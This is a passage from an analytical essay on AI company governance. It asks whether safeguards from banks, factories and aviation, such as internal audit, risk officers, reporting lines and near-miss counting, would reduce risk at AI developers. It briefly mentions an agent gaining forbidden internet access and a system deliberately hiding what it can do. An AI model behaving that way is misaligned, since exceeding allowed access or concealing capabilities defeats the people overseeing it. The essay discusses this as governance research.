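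But these are only examples, and the code doesn't require a company to reach a particular score in its survey or publish the results. A developer could get a high score by asking whether staff "know how to raise a concern", without asking whether they expect to suffer for raising one.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The criteria included the tone set by leaders, risk culture and whether staff can speak up. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company could reach an estimated 52% by adopting the best practices already found across the twelve frameworks.

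The scores are based on what companies publish, not how they behave. A developer gets credit for describing a way to raise concerns even if its executives ignore the people who use it, and gets none for letting engineers argue freely with the chief executive if nobody wrote that down. OpenAI had already published its policy on raising concerns when the two employees e-mailed executives about monitoring, but an evaluator could not have learned from the policy how the executives would reply.

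## Whether the findings transfer to AI developers

Published policies are weak evidence of how AI developers behave, and good studies of whether their safeguards prevent harm are hard to find. People who advise these companies therefore draw on findings from banks, factories and airlines. Whether a finding transfers depends on why the safeguard worked in its original setting and whether the same cause exists at a company that trains AI models.

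### The case for borrowing from other industries

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) proposed that AI companies adopt a risk management model common in banking. The researchers and product managers who build an AI system are responsible for its risks. Specialists such as risk managers and lawyers support them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors check the work of both groups and report directly to the board. At the valve company, these roles would belong to the production manager, the quality department and an auditor whom the plant director can't dismiss.

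In a 2015 survey that Schuett cites, 75% of internal auditors said their organisation followed this model, although the survey left out anyone unfamiliar with it. Popularity is weak evidence that the model works, and Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. There is a little more evidence on internal audit alone. In a survey of managers at 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units at the same company. They may have felt safer only because somebody had checked their unit. Schuett warned that findings from other industries "might not generalize to an AI context", because AI companies concentrate on research and because the risks of such a general technology are unusually broad.

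Schuett made a detailed case for internal audit in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). Directors usually work part-time and depend on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. An internal auditor gives them a second account, which OpenAI's directors seem to have lacked in 2023. The auditor could also attend the meetings where staff interpret test results. If a developer has promised to pause whenever its safeguards are inadequate, everyone at those meetings has a strong reason to judge them adequate, because a pause would be extremely expensive. Schuett accepted that executives often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people know both AI and auditing.

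Others want to apply ideas about safety culture to AI. According to Manheim's summary of *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023), most safety measures turn into box-ticking if people don't care about safety, but audits and standards help those who do. This is close to the view that formal mechanisms depend on implicit ones.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, go further and reject the idea that AI is so new that safety has to be reinvented for it. They argue that accidents can happen even when every component works as intended, so good test scores don't establish that a model is safe to use. In one of their examples, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX was safe because it had performed well in a military tanker. But the subsystem differed in the new aircraft, and Boeing didn't tell pilots about important differences. An AI developer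 could make a similar mistake by relying on tests of a chatbot when releasing an agent that can run programs by itself.

Kroll and colleagues recommend senior safety roles, rewards for persistent critics and honest reviews after near misses. But their examples come mostly from disasters. Constant time pressure and weak controls may be almost as common at companies that never had a disaster, so the examples can't show how much these conditions raise the risk. Kroll and colleagues also decline to discuss hypothetical future AI, so it is unclear whether their lessons would apply to a system that deliberately hides what it can do.

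### A decision that breaks no rule

The main argument against applying these findings to AI developers is that the most dangerous act at a developer may be a release that the chief executive has approved. Ethics programmes mostly try to stop employees from breaking their organisation's rules. If executives read the test results, consider the risk acceptable and launch a model that later causes a disaster, they may not have broken any rule, in which case an employee who objects has only a disagreement to report.

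The engineer at the valve company is in a much stronger position because she can point to a required test. If the procedures required only "adequate" testing and the plant director sincerely thought one day was enough, a code, a hotline and a disciplinary policy would not help her much.

Many AI developers' rules resemble this vaguer version. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), another version of the comparison of twelve developers' frameworks, found that most of them used phrases such as "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. In most cases the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether to go ahead. None of the developers stated what probability of severe harm they would consider unacceptable.

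This problem is partly fixable. A developer could promise not to release a model if more than 1% of attempts to trick it into ignoring its safeguards succeed. Releasing the model after a 3% result would then be a clear breach, which an employee could report and an auditor could confirm. But California can now fine developers for violating their own frameworks, so a precise promise carries a legal risk that a vague one does not.

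The objection is also weaker against findings about bodies that review lawful decisions. Bank risk officers and medical research boards assess projects that may be legal but too dangerous. Evidence about them is more relevant to a model release than evidence about padded expense claims, though it is not strong.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* raises a related worry that AI risk management will produce technical practices that suit large companies and their experts but don't reduce harm enough. Krawiec made a similar complaint about compliance programmes. This is a reason to test whether each borrowed practice reduces harm, since a developer may prefer the practices that interfere least with its plans.

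### Rare harms, rivals and secrecy

Most studies of ethics programmes measure frequent, fairly small offences, whereas the harms people fear most from AI are rare and very large. Manheim points out that people pay more attention to a risk if they encounter it often or would suffer from it themselves, but most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on other people. Industries such as aviation improved by learning from accidents, but Stelling and colleagues note that learning from accidents would not work for a global, irreversible harm.

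The difference is smaller for the mistakes that come before a disaster. Leaving a test unmonitored or ignoring an alert is an ordinary lapse. Feedback for supervisors or a good reporting line may reduce such lapses at an AI developer as well as in a factory.

Misconduct by leaders is harder to prevent. Advice to "set the right tone at the top" doesn't help if leaders are the ones in a hurry, so the developer needs safeguards that its leaders don't control.

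Researchers with scarce skills can often find another job, which gives them some influence. Schuett and colleagues mention that employees could threaten to leave if a company violates its ethics principles. But employees may use the same threat to protect the company's growth, as OpenAI's staff did when they demanded Altman's return.

Competition can weaken even sincere leaders' commitment to safeguards. A valve manufacturer that delays a shipment may lose a customer, but an AI developer that delays a model may also believe that a less careful rival will release something similar anyway. Stelling and colleagues found that both OpenAI and Anthropic had clauses allowing them to judge their safeguards against competitors' practices. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. The added risk from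 one more model may be small in that case, but if every developer reasons this way, all of them can end up with the standards of the least careful developer.

Competition alone doesn't make safety impossible. Airlines and manufacturers have rivals too, and the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, cite the aluminium company Alcoa for its remarkable record of both safety and profit from 1989 to 2000. But Alcoa's own workers were the people most at risk, and a manufacturer saves some money when it has fewer accidents. An AI developer may gain much less from preventing harm to strangers, unless courts or regulators make it pay for that harm.

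Outsiders also find it hard to check what developers do. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, describe "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) adds that this opacity makes it difficult to verify safety claims or decide who is responsible after an accident. Researchers in Gujarat could measure chimney smoke themselves, whereas outside researchers need a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model. Secrecy makes it more important that employees can speak up, but also easier for a company to call their warnings a breach of confidence.

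### Five findings at an AI developer

These differences matter less for findings that depend on ordinary employees, who probably respond to incentives at an AI developer much as they do elsewhere. Other findings depend on a superior, regulator or measurement that may not exist there.

| Finding from other industries | Is its cause present at AI developers? | Confidence that it transfers |
|---|---|---|
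| Enforcing a code matters more than having one | Yes for staff, but executives have little to fear | Fairly high for staff rules, low for release decisions |
| A programme does harm if staff think it exists to protect management | Yes | Moderate |
| Risk officers need high rank | Partly, because few developers have such an officer | Fairly low |
| Auditors favour whoever chooses and pays them | Yes, and developers also control access | High for the problem, moderate for the remedy |
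| Culture wears away under schedule pressure | Yes | Moderate |

**Enforcement.** Employees everywhere watch what happens to colleagues who break a rule. After the dismissals of October 2026, staff at OpenAI had strong reason to take its rules on sensitive information seriously. It is much less clear who would enforce a safety framework against the executives who approved a release. Stelling and colleagues report that California's maximum fine for breaking a framework is $1 million per violation, and that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. If a new model brought in $10 million a day, the company would earn back the maximum fine for one violation in less than two and a half hours. Executives might then treat the fine as a price, as parents treated the fines at the Israeli day-care centres.

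**Self-protection.** Treviño and colleagues found that employees' belief that an ethics programme exists to protect top management from blame was among the most damaging factors in such programmes. This belief could easily arise at an AI developer. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022) reports interviews with people who work on AI systems, including a consultant who complained that some organisations analysed hazards mainly to placate newer staff. In a discussion of *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard*, an online essay about safety at AI developers, one participant suggested separating the rules that matter from those that only protect people from blame, so that staff don't learn to ignore both. These are only two opinions. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody knows how large its effect would be.

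Banks whose risk officers had more status took somewhat fewer risks. Most AI developers can't yet test whether the same holds for them, because eight of the twelve frameworks scored zero for an executive risk officer. Anthropic described the role in the most detail, but its Responsible Scaling Officer also approves training and release decisions. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer was supposed to make these decisions or challenge them. At OpenAI, executives can make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group taking part.

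Banks and AI developers also differ in who bears the loss. When a bank makes reckless loans, its shareholders lose money, so its directors have a financial reason to listen to the risk officer. If most of the harm from an AI model would fall on the public, the developer might listen to a senior officer and still not change its decision. High rank would probably help, but the evidence from banks is of little use in estimating how much.

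The Gujarat trial showed that auditors report more honestly when their pay and future work don't depend on the company they inspect. AI developers have a similar influence over their evaluators. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned METR to evaluate their models, and compares this to external audit. A nonprofit evaluator may care more about the truth than a pollution auditor does, but it still needs the developer to give it access to the next model. All twelve frameworks scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, so OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo on publishing findings is an improvement.

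The remedy is harder to copy for AI developers. In Gujarat, a second team could repeat the auditors' readings with the same kind of equipment, but there is no comparable standard for testing whether an AI agent would misbehave. Somebody would also have to act on honest reports, as the state could by closing a plant.

Internal auditors could fill some of the gaps between outside evaluations. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that checks on developers extended beyond particular models and security controls to how the companies make decisions. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to assign responsibility for such checks and report the results to the board or a similar body. An internal auditor could do this work and see more than an outside evaluator, but would be less independent.

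**Schedule pressure.** Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of about 110 days between major model releases, so an annual audit would come after roughly three of them. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) describes a scenario in which a safety filter is poor because an analyst doesn't have time before launch to review a dataset and tell the product manager what the filter needs. That scenario is hypothetical and comes from an exercise in finding hazards, but there is a real example of schedule pressure at OpenAI, where executives responded to warnings about monitoring by citing the release date.

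The evidence that such pressure gradually erodes a culture comes mainly from NASA and Boeing. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that Boeing's culture failed even though the aviation industry emphasises safety culture. AI developers have less of a safety culture to draw on. Manheim points out that safety cultures elsewhere rely on routines such as checklists and exercises, which don't suit most AI risks, and that AI companies took many of their norms from academia and start-ups. Gomez and colleagues expect a developer's decision-making structure to change more slowly than its models, but OpenAI has closed one safety team and split up another since 2024.

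### Why the record of serious incidents is too short

The most direct test would compare serious incidents at developers with and without a particular safeguard. Suppose five developers adopt an independent internal audit and five do not, and researchers follow all ten for three years, giving 15 company-years in each group. Suppose also that the audit works very well, halving the yearly chance of a serious incident from 10% to 5%.

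The researchers should expect 15 × 10%, or 1.5 incidents, in the group without the safeguard, and 15 × 5%, or 0.75, in the group with it. Real counts are whole numbers and depend heavily on luck:

| Result after three years | Chance |
|---|---|
| Fewer incidents at developers with the safeguard | 56% |
| The same number in both groups | 26% |
| More incidents at developers with the safeguard | 18% |

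A safeguard that halves the risk would therefore fail to show any advantage 44% of the time. Even one incident with the safeguard and two without it would be weak evidence, because that result is also quite likely if the safeguard does nothing. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, researchers would need about 430 company-years of data in each group. With six developers in each group, collecting that much data would take more than 70 years.

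A clean record is equally weak evidence. If five developers have no serious incident in three years, that is still compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 18% at each. Sceptics can't conclude much from a single disaster either, since even a developer with a 5% yearly risk has a 14% chance of at least one serious incident in three years.

The calculation also depends on the optimistic assumptions that the two groups are otherwise alike, that their incidents are independent and that researchers hear about all of them. In practice, AI models change every few months, so the risk might rise even while a safeguard works well.

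### What researchers could measure instead

Near misses, such as an agent gaining forbidden internet access before anyone stops it, are more common than disasters, so counting them can give an answer sooner. If developers without the safeguard averaged ten a year and those with it averaged five, the expected totals over 15 company-years in each group would be 150 and 75. Chance would typically change that gap of 75 by about 15, so the difference would be easy to detect.

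The number of near misses recorded would still depend on how well each developer looks for them. Outsiders could estimate each developer's detection rate by secretly staging the same 20 violations at every developer. If one developer's monitoring catches ten of the 20 and also records 30 real near misses, the true number is probably nearer 60. This works only if the staged violations are about as hard to detect as real ones. The count is also useful only if near misses share causes with the disasters people want to prevent. Otherwise, a developer could reduce trivial near misses and remain just as dangerous.

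Staff surveys could cover problems that monitoring software doesn't detect. An outside body could survey employees at every developer anonymously, using the same questions about raising concerns. It should include people who recently left, because the strongest critics may be among them. Safety teams are often small, so to keep answers anonymous, the body would have to combine theirs with those of other teams before publishing the results.

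An auditor could also examine how managers resolved individual concerns. Gomez and colleagues list staff interviews and incident records among the sources internal auditors could use. The auditor could choose 50 concerns at random from these sources and record who answered each one, how long it took, and whether the answer dealt with the risk. A concern would count as unresolved if the reply mentioned only the launch date. These results would be more informative than some of the indicators Schuett suggests for risk management, such as the share of staff who have had training, which mainly measures attendance.

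A developer could test whether a new rule caused an improvement by introducing it in stages. Zohar and Polachek ran a randomised trial with 26 factory teams, although Schuett thought randomised trials of changes to organisations were not feasible. Suppose a developer with 40 teams requires a written answer to every safety concern within ten days. It applies the rule to 20 randomly chosen teams in January and to the others in July. By June, the share of concerns without an answer has fallen from 40% to 20% in the first 20 teams and from 40% to 35% in the others. The rule would then account for about 15 of the 20 percentage points, and other changes at the company would account for the rest.

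A trial like this can't show whether executives would delay a profitable release, because they make that decision for the whole company. Researchers would have to compare developers that adopt a rule at different times, and account for the possibility that more careful developers may adopt it earlier. The White House accord won't help much, because its signatories agreed to the same dates. Regulators could create a better comparison by starting mandatory audits at a randomly chosen half of the developers six months before the rest.
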